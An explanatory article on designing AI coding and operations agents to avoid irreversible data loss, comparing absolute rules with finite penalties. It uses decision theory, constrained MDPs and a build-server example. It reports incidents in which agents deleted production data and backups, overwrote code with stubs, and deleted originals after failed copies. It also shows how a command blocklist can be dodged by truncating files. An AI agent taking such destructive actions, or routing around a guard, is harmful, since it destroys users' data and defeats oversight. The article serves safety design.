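# Absolute rules and finite penalties for irreversible data loss in AI agents

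## What counts as irreversible data loss, and what are the two designs?

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks by running commands and calling tools on a computer. An operations agent does similar work on servers, databases and storage. Either can destroy data that nobody can restore, and designers have two broad ways to guard against this. They can make avoiding such loss an absolute rule that no task may override, or they can treat the loss as a very large but finite penalty that the agent weighs against the value of the task.

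The two designs often produce the same behaviour, since an agent that can finish its job without touching anything valuable will do so under either. They lead to different behaviour when a useful action carries a small chance of destroying something, as many useful actions on a real machine do.

An AI agent is built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model can act on files only by writing a request in a fixed format (a tool call). A conventional program around the model (the harness) executes the request and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions that run through hundreds of these rounds on a user's own machine with the user's privileges, so the agent can delete anything the user could. The most important tool here is the shell,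 through which an agent can run almost any command a person could type.

### Ordinary commands that destroy data

Programmers use the dangerous commands every day, and the instruction that leads to them may not mention deletion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's coding models, says that requests such as "clean the folder" and "reset the branch" can hide the first four commands below. Three of those belong to Git, the program most programmers use to keep the history of their files. A commit is a version saved in that history.

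- `rm -rf` removes a directory and everything in it, without asking. According to *RM(1)*, the command's manual page, someone with enough expertise or time may still recover some of the contents.
- `git reset --hard` overwrites the working files with the version from a chosen commit, so any edits since then that nobody committed vanish. By the account in Git's manual, it may also overwrite files that Git was not tracking.
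- `git clean` deletes files that Git does not track. With the option `-x` it also deletes files that the programmer told Git to ignore. Git's manual presents this as a way to clear out build products, but ignored files often include local settings and passwords as well.
- `git push --force` replaces the history on a shared server with the sender's own version. As Git's manual explains, the server can lose commits this way, including work that a colleague added in the meantime.
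- `DROP TABLE` removes a table from a database, along with its indexes, rules, triggers and constraints. PostgreSQL's *DROP TABLE(7)* points to `DELETE` and `TRUNCATE` for emptying a table without destroying it, which is little comfort to whoever needed the rows.
- Deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk rented from a cloud provider) removes everything on it in one call. After that, according to AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS volume*, the data is gone, unless the customer stored a snapshot beforehand or had set up a recycle bin that retains the volume.
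- Overwriting a file with new contents leaves a file of the same name in the same place. No command that looks like a deletion ever runs.

An agent can also carry out the same deletion in many ways. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested classifiers that inspect an agent's commands before they run. The rules for those classifiers also cover truncating a file to zero bytes, emptying the trash, resetting a database through a web framework's own tools, and calling Python's file-removal functions.

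Agents have done real damage with such commands. One deleted the production volume of the company PocketOS and every volume-level backup in nine seconds, according to an incident record that Beno cites. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of which 207 involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the operation was known, overwriting accounted for 44%, deletion for 39%, and leaks of secrets for the rest. Some agents overwrote working source code with placeholder stubs. Some deletions were caused by syntax mistakes. For example, an agent that tried to delete a file named `~` deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell treats a bare tilde as shorthand for that directory.

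People post reports when something has gone wrong, so these percentages describe the kinds of harm but not how often agents cause it. The order of the two largest groups still matters for design, because a guard that checks only for deletion commands misses the larger one.

### When a loss is irreversible

Irreversible data loss is the destruction or overwriting of data that nobody can restore from any copy in time for it to be useful. The same command can cause reversible or irreversible loss. If an agent runs `rm -rf` on a folder of downloaded libraries, it can download them again in a few minutes, but if it runs the command on the only copy of a year's measurements, nobody can restore them.

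Whether data loss is irreversible depends mostly on whether a copy exists. According to Wizard Zines, a publisher of programming guides, code that has been committed to Git can be recovered, but `git reset --hard` and `git clean` discard work that was never committed. Running `git reset --hard` five minutes after a commit therefore loses at most five minutes of work, while running it after a long day without a commit can lose the whole day's work. Databases work similarly. *Locating the recovery point just before a dropped table*, a guide for PostgreSQL administrators, explains how to find the exact point in the database's log where a table was dropped, so that everything up to that moment can be restored. This works only if the administrator had a full backup and an archive of the logs before the table was dropped.

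Copies also expire. When a reset leaves commits outside the current history, Git keeps a record that leads back to them, by default for 30 days according to its manual. After that, routine clean-up may delete the underlying data if it is more than two weeks old. After an ordinary `rm`, the contents stay on the disk until something writes over them. That can happen within a few seconds on a busy system with a nearly full disk, according to the manual page for GNU's *shred*, a tool for erasing files beyond recovery. Even an intact backup may take too long to restore to be useful to its owner, for example if it takes a week and a shop has to ship its orders tomorrow.

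Then there is the price of recovery. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course in the middle of a task, has a formal definition of a reversible action. An action $a$ is reversible if there is an inverse action $a^{-1}$ such that

$$\text{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \text{exec}(a) \equiv \text{id},$$

meaning that executing $a$ and then $a^{-1}$ leaves the world as it was. An action is irreversible if no compensating action exists "or its cost is prohibitive". That last clause brings in a judgement about worth, since a forensic laboratory's fee is prohibitive for a cache and may be a bargain for a company's accounts. The reports that Zhong and colleagues gathered spread across the whole range. Where they could tell how recovery went, 31% of cases were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% were unrecoverable in whole or in part. (The 40% includes some leaked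 credentials. A leak cannot be recalled, but the owner still has the password, so it is a different harm from data loss.)

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set stricter terms. They grade agents' actions in five classes, from no effect to irreversible. An action counts as exactly restorable only if the earlier state was recorded in full, the agent or whoever it acts for already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. The condition about authority is easy to overlook, but if only an administrator can open a backup, the agent may be unable to use it while that administrator is on holiday.

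Their experiments also showed that undoing an agent's action can itself destroy data. They let a simulated agent edit a file, let a later writer change it further, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. In all eight such cases, this brought back the original bytes but erased the later writer's work. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the later work when the two changes were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they overlapped. The same problem occurred in databases. Dropping a table that an agent had created returned the database to exactly its earlier state, but erased a row that had been added in the meantime. These tests were small and hand-built, so they cannot show how common the problem is.

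### The two designs

An agent about to delete something therefore rarely knows whether the deletion is final. It can look for other copies and check how old they are and who can restore them, but it still has only a probability, perhaps a very low one, that the deletion is final. The two designs differ in how that probability affects the agent's decision.

Under an absolute rule, avoiding data loss has lexical priority over task value (what completing the assigned task is worth). The ordering works as in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. Task value matters only between options with the same risk of data loss, so no task is valuable enough to justify any extra risk.

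Under a finite penalty, data loss subtracts a large but limited amount from the agent's score, in the same units as task value. The agent compares options by expected value, the average of each option's possible results weighted by their probabilities. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 points counts as a loss of 10. A valuable enough task can therefore justify some risk of data loss, and a small enough risk hardly affects the choice.

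The weighing can also take place in words, without any numbers. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reproduces a prompt in which the developers set the low cost of pausing to confirm against the possibly very high cost of lost work. (The same prompt lists destructive operations that need the user's confirmation, so it is not a pure case of either design.)

"Never lose data" is still ambiguous as an absolute rule, because it can govern results or conduct. Under an outcome rule, which governs results, the agent first minimises the probability of data loss, then maximises task value among the options that tie. The rule doesn't restrict particular commands, so the agent may use `rm` if no other option has a lower probability of loss.

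An action rule forbids listed kinds of destructive commands, whatever their likely result. Beno's rule against permanent deletion is close to a pure example. It flags `rm` "whatever the target", even when the target is `node_modules`, a folder of libraries that anyone can download again. One of the two wordings that Beno tested adds that "an earlier backup does not change the deletion". The recommended setting is to block the command. Moving a file to the trash does not count as permanent deletion, and neither does overwriting it with new contents, for which Beno has a separate rule that asks the user by default. With an action rule, the agent doesn't have to estimate what a directory contains or who else has a copy, but the rule treats a cache the same as a doctoral thesis.

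A threshold rule forbids every option whose probability of data loss exceeds a stated limit, and ranks the rest by task value. As with an outcome rule, no task value makes a forbidden option acceptable. The rule ignores differences in probability among the permitted options, so a risk just under the limit counts the same as no risk.

### A full disk on a build server

A simple case shows how the designs differ. Suppose the disk is full on a build server, a machine that assembles a team's software from its source code and tests it. Builds have stopped, and an agent has to free up space. The agent finds a large old directory that looks like leftovers, but there is a slight chance that it contains the only copy of somebody's work. That work, if it exists, is worth 50,000 in the same units used to value the task.

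| Option | What the agent does | Task value | Probability of destroying the only copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deletes the directory at once | 200 | 0.1% |
| B | Copies the directory to other storage, then deletes it | 170 | 0.001% |
| C | Stops and asks a person | 80 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but their order is realistic. The task is worth less under B than under A because copying takes time, and still less under C because waiting for a person takes longer. Option A would soon become irreversible, because on a disk this full the next builds would overwrite the freed space.

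Option B keeps a small probability of loss because a copy can fail without anyone noticing. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reconstructed an incident with iCloud placeholders, which are local stand-ins for files whose contents are on Apple's servers. It tested two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, three times each, and every time the agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. Copying first gave no protection in that setting, so the 0.001% in the table applies only if the copy contains the data.

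The agent takes option C under the outcome rule. It takes option B under a finite penalty equal to the value of the work, and also under a threshold rule with a limit of 0.01%. An action rule with `rm` on its list leaves only option C, because option B ends in the same deletion as option A.

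## How does an absolute rule rank an agent's options?

On the full build server, the outcome rule led the agent to option C, stopping to ask a person, even though C is worth less than half as much as either alternative. The reason is easiest to see with each option written as a pair of numbers. The safety entry is minus the probability of data loss, so that a larger number is better, and the task entry is the task value:

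$$A = (-0.001,\ 200) \qquad B = (-0.00001,\ 170) \qquad C = (0,\ 80)$$

Lexicographic comparison is the dictionary ordering applied to such lists, with the larger number winning at the first entry where they differ. For lists $u$ and $v$ of any length,

$$u >_{\text{lex}} v \iff \text{for some } k:\ u_1 = v_1,\ \dots,\ u_{k-1} = v_{k-1} \text{ and } u_k > v_k.$$

C ranks above B because 0 is larger than −0.00001, and B ranks above A because −0.00001 is larger than −0.001. These differences settle the ranking, so the agent never compares the task entries. Even if option B's task entry were 170 million, the agent would still ask a person.

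The task entry would break a tie in the probability of loss, for example if the agent could ask either of two colleagues and one of them answers faster. Two estimated probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so a designer may want to treat small differences in risk as ties, but this can make the agent's preferences circular. Suppose the agent ignores differences below 0.01 percentage points and has three options with loss probabilities of 0, 0.008% and 0.016%, and task values of 80, 90 and 100. It prefers the 90 to the 80 and the 100 to the 90, since it ignores the difference in risk in each case, but it prefers the 80 to the 100 because that difference is too large to ignore.

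### The axiom that the rule breaks

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty attaches one number, a utility, to each outcome and ranks options by their average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, worked out in the 1940s when this is possible. They considered preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Such preferences fit the single-number form exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

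- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

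The outcome rule (without a tolerance) satisfies completeness and transitivity, because any two pairs of numbers can be compared in dictionary order and that order has no cycles. It also satisfies independence, because mixing two lotteries with the same third one multiplies the difference between their pairs by a positive number, so the same pair still has the larger entry at the first place where they differ.

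An absolute rule against data loss violates continuity. Suppose doing the job with all data intact is worth 200 and asking a person is worth 80. The agent prefers to do the job if there is no chance of losing the data, but prefers to ask if the chance is even one in a trillion. No probability of loss makes it indifferent between the two. Under a finite penalty of 50,000, the agent is indifferent when the probability of loss is 0.24%, because the expected loss of 120 then equals the difference between 200 and 80.

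Breaking continuity is probably not irrational in the way that circular preferences are. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) reports the view that theorists may have adopted the continuity axiom more for mathematical convenience than because it describes behaviour well. The paper also describes a rule for investors that the economist John Chipman studied, which is to minimise the probability of ruin and then, among gambles with the same probability of ruin, to maximise expected wealth. Chipman's rule becomes the outcome rule when "ruin" is replaced by "data loss" and "wealth" by "task value".

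The mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that even without the continuity axiom, preferences that satisfy the other three axioms have an expected-utility form, but each outcome gets a list of numbers instead of a single number. The agent averages each entry over the possible outcomes and compares the resulting lists lexicographically.

Blume and colleagues sketch a proof that shows where the list comes from. With $n$ possible outcomes, the lotteries fill a space of $n-1$ dimensions, and the changes that the agent regards as improvements form a cone in that space. A standard geometric theorem supplies a linear function that is never negative on the cone. Where the function is positive, it settles the comparison, and it becomes the leading entry in the list. The improvements on which it is zero lie in a space with at least one dimension fewer, where the same theorem supplies the next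 entry. The process must stop, so the list has fewer entries than there are outcomes. (With infinitely many outcomes it may need infinitely many entries.)

Different lists can produce the same ranking. Adding a fixed multiple of an earlier entry to a later one in every list changes no choices, because the later entry counts only when the earlier ones are equal. On the build server, a designer could subtract 50,000 times the loss probability from the task entry and the agent would behave the same way. The designer of an absolute rule therefore never has to decide what the data is worth, which is convenient when nobody knows its value.

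### One infinitely bad outcome

Hausner's theorem doesn't give the number of entries that a particular agent needs. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identified a simple condition under which it is two. They single out one outcome, written $o^{\dagger}$, as critically unsafe, and assume an axiom called Safety First. For all lotteries $p$ and $q$ that contain no chance of $o^{\dagger}$, and for every $\varepsilon > 0$,

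$$\varepsilon\, o^{\dagger} + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \ \prec\ q,$$

where $\prec$ means "is worse than". The axiom applies however good $p$ is and however poor $q$ is. If $o^{\dagger}$ is irreversible data loss, a perfect result with a one-in-a-trillion chance of loss is worse than a complete failure that leaves the data intact (and an agent that can never quite rule out loss may end up doing very little).

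The two-part utility follows in a few steps. Any lottery splits into a probability of safety $\alpha$ and a lottery $p$ over what happens if all goes well. Take two lotteries with different probabilities of safety. Both contain some chance of $o^{\dagger}$, and by independence the part that they share cancels. One of them is now free of risk and the other isn't, so by Safety First the risky one is worse. If the probabilities of safety are equal, the whole unsafe part cancels and only the safe parts remain to compare. Shakerinava and colleagues keep continuity for the safe outcomes, so an ordinary utility $u'$ ranks those. The result is

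$$u(o) = \begin{cases} (0,\ u'(o)) & \text{if } o \text{ is safe,}\\ (-1,\ 0) & \text{if } o \text{ is as bad as } o^{\dagger}. \end{cases}$$

Averaging over a lottery gives $(\alpha - 1,\ \alpha\,u'(p))$. Since $\alpha - 1$ is the negative of the probability of loss, this is the same outcome rule, derived from axioms. If the table's task values assume that nothing goes wrong, option A becomes (−0.001, 199.8), and the ranking stays the same.

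This simplicity is a particular drawback for data loss. Every unsafe outcome gets the same utility, (−1, 0), so losing one irreplaceable photograph counts the same as losing a company's whole database. A designer could avoid this by making the safety entry the expected amount of data lost. Hausner's theorem still covers such an agent, but Safety First in this form does not, because it allows only one level of severity.

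### From one choice to a whole session

An agent runs hundreds of commands in a session, so a designer needs to know how the pairs add up. Shakerinava and colleagues model a session as a sequence of events and add an axiom of memorylessness. After any event, either the agent ranks the possible futures as it would have without that event, or the event is terminal and nothing afterwards matters. For a safe event $e$ that isn't terminal, followed by a sequence $\tau$, the two entries are then

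$$u_1(e\cdot\tau) = u_1(\tau), \qquad u_2(e\cdot\tau) = \bigl(1+u_1(\tau)\bigr)\,r(e) + \gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau).$$

Here $r(e)$ is the reward for the event, and $\gamma(e)$ is a multiplier that can make later rewards count for less. When $\tau$ is uncertain, the formula uses the averages of its entries, and $1+u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the rest of the session stays safe. The reward therefore counts only in futures without a disaster.

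The safety entry has no such multiplier. A loss at the five-hundredth command counts in full, so the agent gains nothing by delaying a dangerous step. Small risks also add up. If the agent takes a 0.001% risk 500 times in a session, its safety entry is about −0.005, five times as bad as option A's.

Under these formulas, events as bad as $o^{\dagger}$ are terminal, so a session that contains one has utility (−1, 0) whatever happens next. An agent that has just deleted the only copy of somebody's thesis therefore has no reason to spare the next directory, or to stop and report what it did. To avoid this, a developer would have to restart the count after each loss or grade losses by size.

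Shakerinava and colleagues then ask what the best policies look like. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and the action. In a finite MDP with ordinary discounted rewards, some policy without randomness is always best from every starting state.

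By their theorem, this remains true when rewards are lists and the agent compares totals lexicographically. The proof works in layers, first deleting every action except those that are best for safety in each state. Every policy in the smaller MDP that remains is equally safe, so maximising task value there is an ordinary MDP problem.

As stated, however, the theorem doesn't cover the Safety First agent that the same paper derives. It assumes that every entry has a multiplier below 1, but Safety First fixes the multiplier on the safety entry at exactly 1. This gap is harmless for sessions with a maximum number of commands, because a designer can work backwards from the last command, choosing the lexicographically best action at each step.

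### What changes with a limit in place of a priority

A constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP) is an MDP with several reward functions. The agent maximises the expected total of one while keeping the expected totals of the others above fixed limits. A threshold rule applied to a whole policy has this form: maximise task value, subject to a probability of data loss of at most 0.01%. This rule has quite different properties from the outcome rule, although it looks like a milder version of it.

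Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives an example with two states, left and right. An agent on the left can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns +1 on the main objective and −1 on the constrained one. An agent on the right stays and earns +1 on both. Only rewards from the immediate step count, and the expected reward on the constrained objective must not fall below zero. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.6, the best policy is to move from there two thirds of the time and otherwise stay, for an expected main reward of 0.8. The best policy without randomness always stays and earns 0.4. If the agent always starts on the left, it must never move.

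So an agent in the same state acts differently depending on how likely it was to start there, and it may have to choose at random. Szepesvári notes that random choices raise difficult questions of accountability. These would be very difficult for an operations agent whose random choices lead it to delete a directory on two days out of three.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show that constrained objectives can violate the independence axiom as well as continuity. The build server example illustrates how independence fails. With a limit of 0.01% on the probability of loss, the agent must choose B over A, since A carries a risk of 0.1%. Suppose there's a 95% chance that a colleague takes over the job first, which is worth 80 and carries no risk. Planning to do A if the colleague doesn't turn up has an overall loss probability of 0.005%, which is within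 the limit, and an expected value of 86. Planning to do B has an expected value of 84.5, so the agent should plan on A. But if the colleague doesn't turn up and the agent checks the limit again, A is forbidden. An agent that follows the outcome rule prefers B to A both when it makes the plan and after the colleague fails to appear.

An appendix to *Beyond Scalar Rewards* compares the methods using a picture of an agent that has to reach a target on the far side of an unsafe region. The cost $C$ is the length of the agent's path, and the risk $R$ is the portion of the path inside the region.

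| Method | What the agent minimises | Path in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | $C$, subject to $R \le \delta$ | Around the region if $\delta$ is zero, through it otherwise |
| Penalty | $C + \lambda R$ | Shorter, partly through the region |
| Lexicographic | $R$ first, then $C$ | Around the region |

The picture favours the lexicographic method somewhat, because a completely safe path exists and isn't much longer. With a large enough $\lambda$, the penalty method can also produce a path around the region. Shakerinava and colleagues write that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where the objectives cannot be traded off, which may be less common in practice.

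### The argument that no finite number is enough

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) makes the best recent case for giving something absolute priority. A scale of value is Archimedean if enough repetitions of any small gain add up to more than any large one. Ordinary numbers have this property, but lists compared lexicographically do not, because no number of gains in the task entry can make up for a worse safety entry.

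They study shutdown and start from three premises: the agent must never block a shutdown that the human has ordered, it must never cause one that the human hasn't ordered, and its preferences about shutdown and its preferences about tasks must not depend on each other. The last premise implies that the agent's utility is a sum of a shutdown part and a task part. One way to secure obedience is then to add a bonus $\gamma$ for following the instruction that is larger than any difference in task value.

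This works for a single task, but the values of several tasks add up, so $\gamma$ has to grow with the number of tasks, which has no upper limit. An infinite bonus doesn't help either, because infinity plus 80 equals infinity plus 200, so the agent can no longer tell a good task from a poor one. With a lexicographic pair, any positive number in the shutdown entry is enough for any number of tasks.

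The same arithmetic applies to data. A penalty of 50,000 points far outweighs the 120-point difference between options A and C, but doing 417 such jobs the fast way gains 50,040 points. An agent that weighed that total gain against the certain loss of the dataset would accept the loss.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what the data is worth. The argument starts from the premise that the agent must *never* block a shutdown, which is already an absolute priority. It therefore shows how to build such a priority into an agent, but it isn't a reason to want one for anything else. There are good reasons to want one for shutdown, since people rely on shutdown to correct an agent whose values have gone wrong. But most data has finite value, and an owner who values a dataset at 50,000 points might be content to lose it in exchange for finished work worth 50,040.

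Benavoli and colleagues also limit their claim. A strict rule against killing, placed above all tasks, might stop a robot from driving to fetch a coffee, because driving always carries some chance of killing a person. Shutdown is an easier case because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences. Data loss looks more like driving, since the agent can rarely be certain that a good copy exists.

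A large finite penalty can also give the same ranking as absolute priority when the possibilities are limited, but no single penalty does so for every set of options. On the build server, any penalty above 9 million gives the ranking C, B, A. If the agent also has an option worth 170 with a one-in-a-billion chance of loss, the penalty must exceed 90 billion for it to still choose C.

Two papers rely on bounded values to make a finite penalty or weight sufficient. Balogh's *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) studies a simulated agent that must not neglect or poison people who ask it for water. It finds that a fixed penalty can be sufficient if the agent's own values are bounded and the penalty is large enough. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds up five scores, four for safety and one for the task, with weights far enough apart that the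 safety scores dominate. The weight on low impact must be more than $2B/|c_{\min}|$ times the weight on the task, where $B$ caps the task value and $c_{\min}$ is in effect the smallest penalty that an action with any impact can receive. As that penalty approaches zero, the required weight grows without limit, so the ranking is lexicographic only if risks come in steps of some minimum size.

### Rules about commands

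An action rule involves none of this arithmetic. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of available actions, $V(a)$ the task value of an action and $F$ a list of forbidden ones, the two kinds of absolute rule are

$$\text{outcome rule:}\quad \operatorname*{lex\,max}_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\ \bigl(-P(\text{loss} \mid a),\ V(a)\bigr) \qquad\qquad \text{action rule:}\quad \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}\setminus F}\ V(a)$$

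Under the action rule, the agent excludes the forbidden actions and picks the most valuable of the rest. The rule doesn't use the probability of loss, but the designer needs a correct list of forbidden actions, because any mistake in it directly affects the agent's behaviour.

Suppose the list for the build server contains only `rm`, and the agent notices an option D, which is to truncate every file in the old directory to zero bytes. D frees the space as quickly as A, and destroys the only copy with the same probability. Under the outcome rule, D ties with A for last place. Under the action rule, D comes first, since it is worth 200 and the only other permitted option is worth 80. The rule has removed one way of destroying the directory and left the agent with every reason to use another. (Beno's rules, which cover truncation, would catch this one.)

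The example also shows that an action rule does not rank results. A and D lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, so they should be equally good under any of the theories above, yet the rule forbids one and the other is the agent's top choice.

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards, removing forbidden actions from an agent's options is called action masking. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines it with a function that returns 1 if it can verify that an action is safe in the current state, and 0 otherwise. The agent may choose only actions that score 1. The function can wrongly reject a safe action but never passes an unsafe one. For that guarantee, designers need a model of the system that covers everything relevant to safety, and at least one permitted action must always remain. Engineers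 can write such a model for a pendulum or a small drone, but nobody has one for a shell on a company's servers, where the effect of a command depends on what people have stored and which copies still exist.

A list of forbidden commands permits whatever its author didn't think of, whereas Krasowski's function blocks whatever it can't verify. If the designer lists the permitted commands instead, mistakes tend to reduce task value more often than they destroy data.

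The set of permitted actions can also be empty. Balogh adds a fallback for this case. The agent scores each action by the worst harm that could follow even if it acts well afterwards, and may choose freely among actions that score at least one half. If none does, it may take only those with the highest score, which minimises that harm.

Action rules and outcome rules also differ in what they make the agent responsible for. Anthropic, in its document on how Claude models should behave, describes a short list of hard constraints as "boundaries or filters on the space of acceptable actions". They restrict Claude's own actions and are not goals for it to promote. Data loss isn't on the list, which covers matters such as weapons capable of mass casualties, but an action rule against deletion works the same way. If the agent notices that a colleague's disk is about to fail, the rule doesn't require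 it to do anything. Under an outcome rule that counts every loss, whatever its cause, the agent would have to drop its own task and try to save the data.

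## How does a finite penalty rank them, and how is its size set?

A finite penalty gives each option a single score. If $V(a)$ is the task value of an action, $p(a)$ is its probability of data loss, and $w$ is the penalty weight, which converts a loss of data into units of task value, the agent chooses the action with the highest

$$S(a) = V(a) - w\,p(a).$$

(Impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing its surroundings, have the same weighted form, as do many of the comparison agents in reinforcement-learning experiments.)

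Suppose the agent compares a risky option $r$ with a safer one $s$. They score the same when the probability of loss under $r$ is

$$p^* = p(s) + \frac{V(r)-V(s)}{w}.$$

The agent takes the risky option if its probability of data loss is below the break-even probability, and the safer option if it is above. On the build server, deleting the directory at once (option A) is worth 30 points more than copying it first (option B). With a weight of 50,000 on data loss, those 30 points justify an extra 0.06 percentage points of risk, which puts the break-even probability at 0.061%. Option A has a 0.1% chance of destroying the only copy, so the agent copies first.

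### How the weight changes the ranking

For any weight, the three scores are

$$S(A) = 200 - 0.001\,w \qquad S(B) = 170 - 0.00001\,w \qquad S(C) = 80,$$

and the ranking changes wherever two of them cross.

| Penalty weight | Ranking | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 30,300 | A, B, C | Deletes at once |
| 30,300 to 120,000 | B, A, C | Copies first |
| 120,000 to 9 million | B, C, A | Copies first |
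| Above 9 million | C, B, A | Stops and asks |

The agent copies the directory first across a range of penalty weights, the highest almost 300 times the lowest. A careful administrator would probably do the same, so the designer needs only a roughly correct penalty weight for the data. The 50,000 used so far is near the lower end of the range. A weight 180 times higher would not change the agent's choice, but at a weight 40% lower, the agent would delete the directory immediately.

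Setting the weight too high protects the data, but it can be a bigger mistake than setting it too low. If the work really is worth 50,000, option B scores 169.5, option A 150 and option C 80. A weight that is too low leads the agent to choose A, which scores 19.5 points less per job on average than B, while a weight above 9 million leads it to choose C, which scores 89.5 points less.

### When a large penalty matches an absolute rule

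Above 9 million, the ranking is that of the outcome rule. For any finite list of options, there is a simple way to find a weight this large. Let $R$ be the largest difference in task value between two options, and $\delta$ the smallest difference between two unequal probabilities of loss. Moving to a riskier option gains at most $R$ and costs at least $w\delta$, so with any weight above $R/\delta$ the extra risk is never worth taking. On the build server this gives 120/0.00001, or 12 million. (The exact figure is lower because options B and C, whose probabilities are the closest, differ in value by only 90.)

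Engineers sometimes use such a weight on purpose. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) describes a timetable that gives completed work strict priority over travel costs. The weight on completed work is a bound plus 1, and the extra 1 makes the priority strict.

No single weight is enough for every problem, because $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small. Linear programming has a similar difficulty. A large enough constant makes a weighted sum agree with a lexicographic ordering, but according to *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025), the weights in earlier results of this kind depend on the limits in the problem's constraints. *Informed deep hierarchical classification* (2024) has a theorem for the general case, but its weights are infinitely small relative to one another, so they cannot all be ordinary numbers.

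Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. An operations agent's environment is neither known nor fixed, because every command can give the agent new options.

Very large weights also cause numerical problems, according to the *Cardinal Optimizer (COPT) User Guide* (2022), the manual for an optimisation program. Computers usually store such numbers to about 16 significant digits, so adding 30 to $10^{18}$ leaves it unchanged. An agent with penalties that large could not tell a good task from a poor one when both carry the same risk.

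### A limit as a penalty that adjusts itself

A threshold rule states a limit on the probability of loss and no price, but it has a close connection with penalties. A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty weight that an algorithm adjusts until the limit holds. With a limit of $\varepsilon$, the agent maximises

$$V(a) - \lambda\,\bigl(p(a) - \varepsilon\bigr),$$

and after each round the algorithm updates the multiplier $\lambda$ by

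$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(p(a) - \varepsilon)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it has room to spare. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that a fixed penalty is the special case in which $\eta$ is zero.

Suppose the limit on the build server is 0.01% and $\lambda$ starts at zero. The agent chooses option A, deleting at once, which is over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises. When $\lambda$ passes about 30,300, the agent switches to option B. The risk is now under the limit, so $\lambda$ slowly falls until the agent goes back to A. In the long run, $\lambda$ hovers around 30,300 and the agent chooses A in about one job out of eleven, so the probability of loss averages exactly 0.01%. This satisfies a limit on the average, but about one directory in eleven still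 faces a risk above 0.01%, which its owner probably wouldn't accept. A threshold rule applied to each job separately would always choose B, and so would any fixed weight in the middle of the table.

Sometimes no fixed weight gives the same choice as a limit. Suppose another option, E, is to delete only the subfolders the agent can trace to an automated build. E is worth 110 and has a 0.0005% chance of destroying the only copy. A threshold rule with a limit of 0.0005% chooses E, because B is over the limit and C is worth less. Under a penalty, E beats C only if the weight is below 6 million and beats B only if the weight is above 12 million, so no weight makes the agent choose E.

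Ramirez and colleagues prove the same thing for a smooth problem, which is to minimise $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. Whatever the weight, the penalised version has its best points only at the ends of the range. One end breaks the limit, and the other stays far below it at a considerable cost. They also trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, landed on the target, while 15 of 20 step sizes for a multiplier did. (They concede that a finer search might well have found a suitable weight.)

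They also argue that limits improve accountability. Anyone can check a claim that the probability of loss is below 0.01%, whereas lowering a penalty's weight from 500,000 to 50,000 weakens the protection and can look like routine tuning. But they recommend limits only for non-negotiable requirements, and accept penalties for quantities with no clear threshold. By this test, most data probably calls for a penalty, because its owner would struggle to explain why a 0.010% risk is acceptable and a 0.011% risk is not.

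A multiplier also needs feedback. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one when training agents on recorded data that includes the cost of each action, because tuning the weight by hand can be slow and depends on the case. On live servers, a 0.1% risk produces a loss only about once in 1,000 jobs, so the algorithm would have to rely on estimated probabilities, and any error in them would carry over into the weight.

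### Putting a price on data

A designer could instead set the weight by adding up what a loss would cost, including the work of re-creating the data, lost business, and harm to third parties. The 50,000 on the build server might consist of 400 hours of work at 75 an hour, 15,000 in delayed orders, and 5,000 in harm to a customer whose records were in the directory. The customer's share is easy to leave out because the company that sets the weight may never have to pay it.

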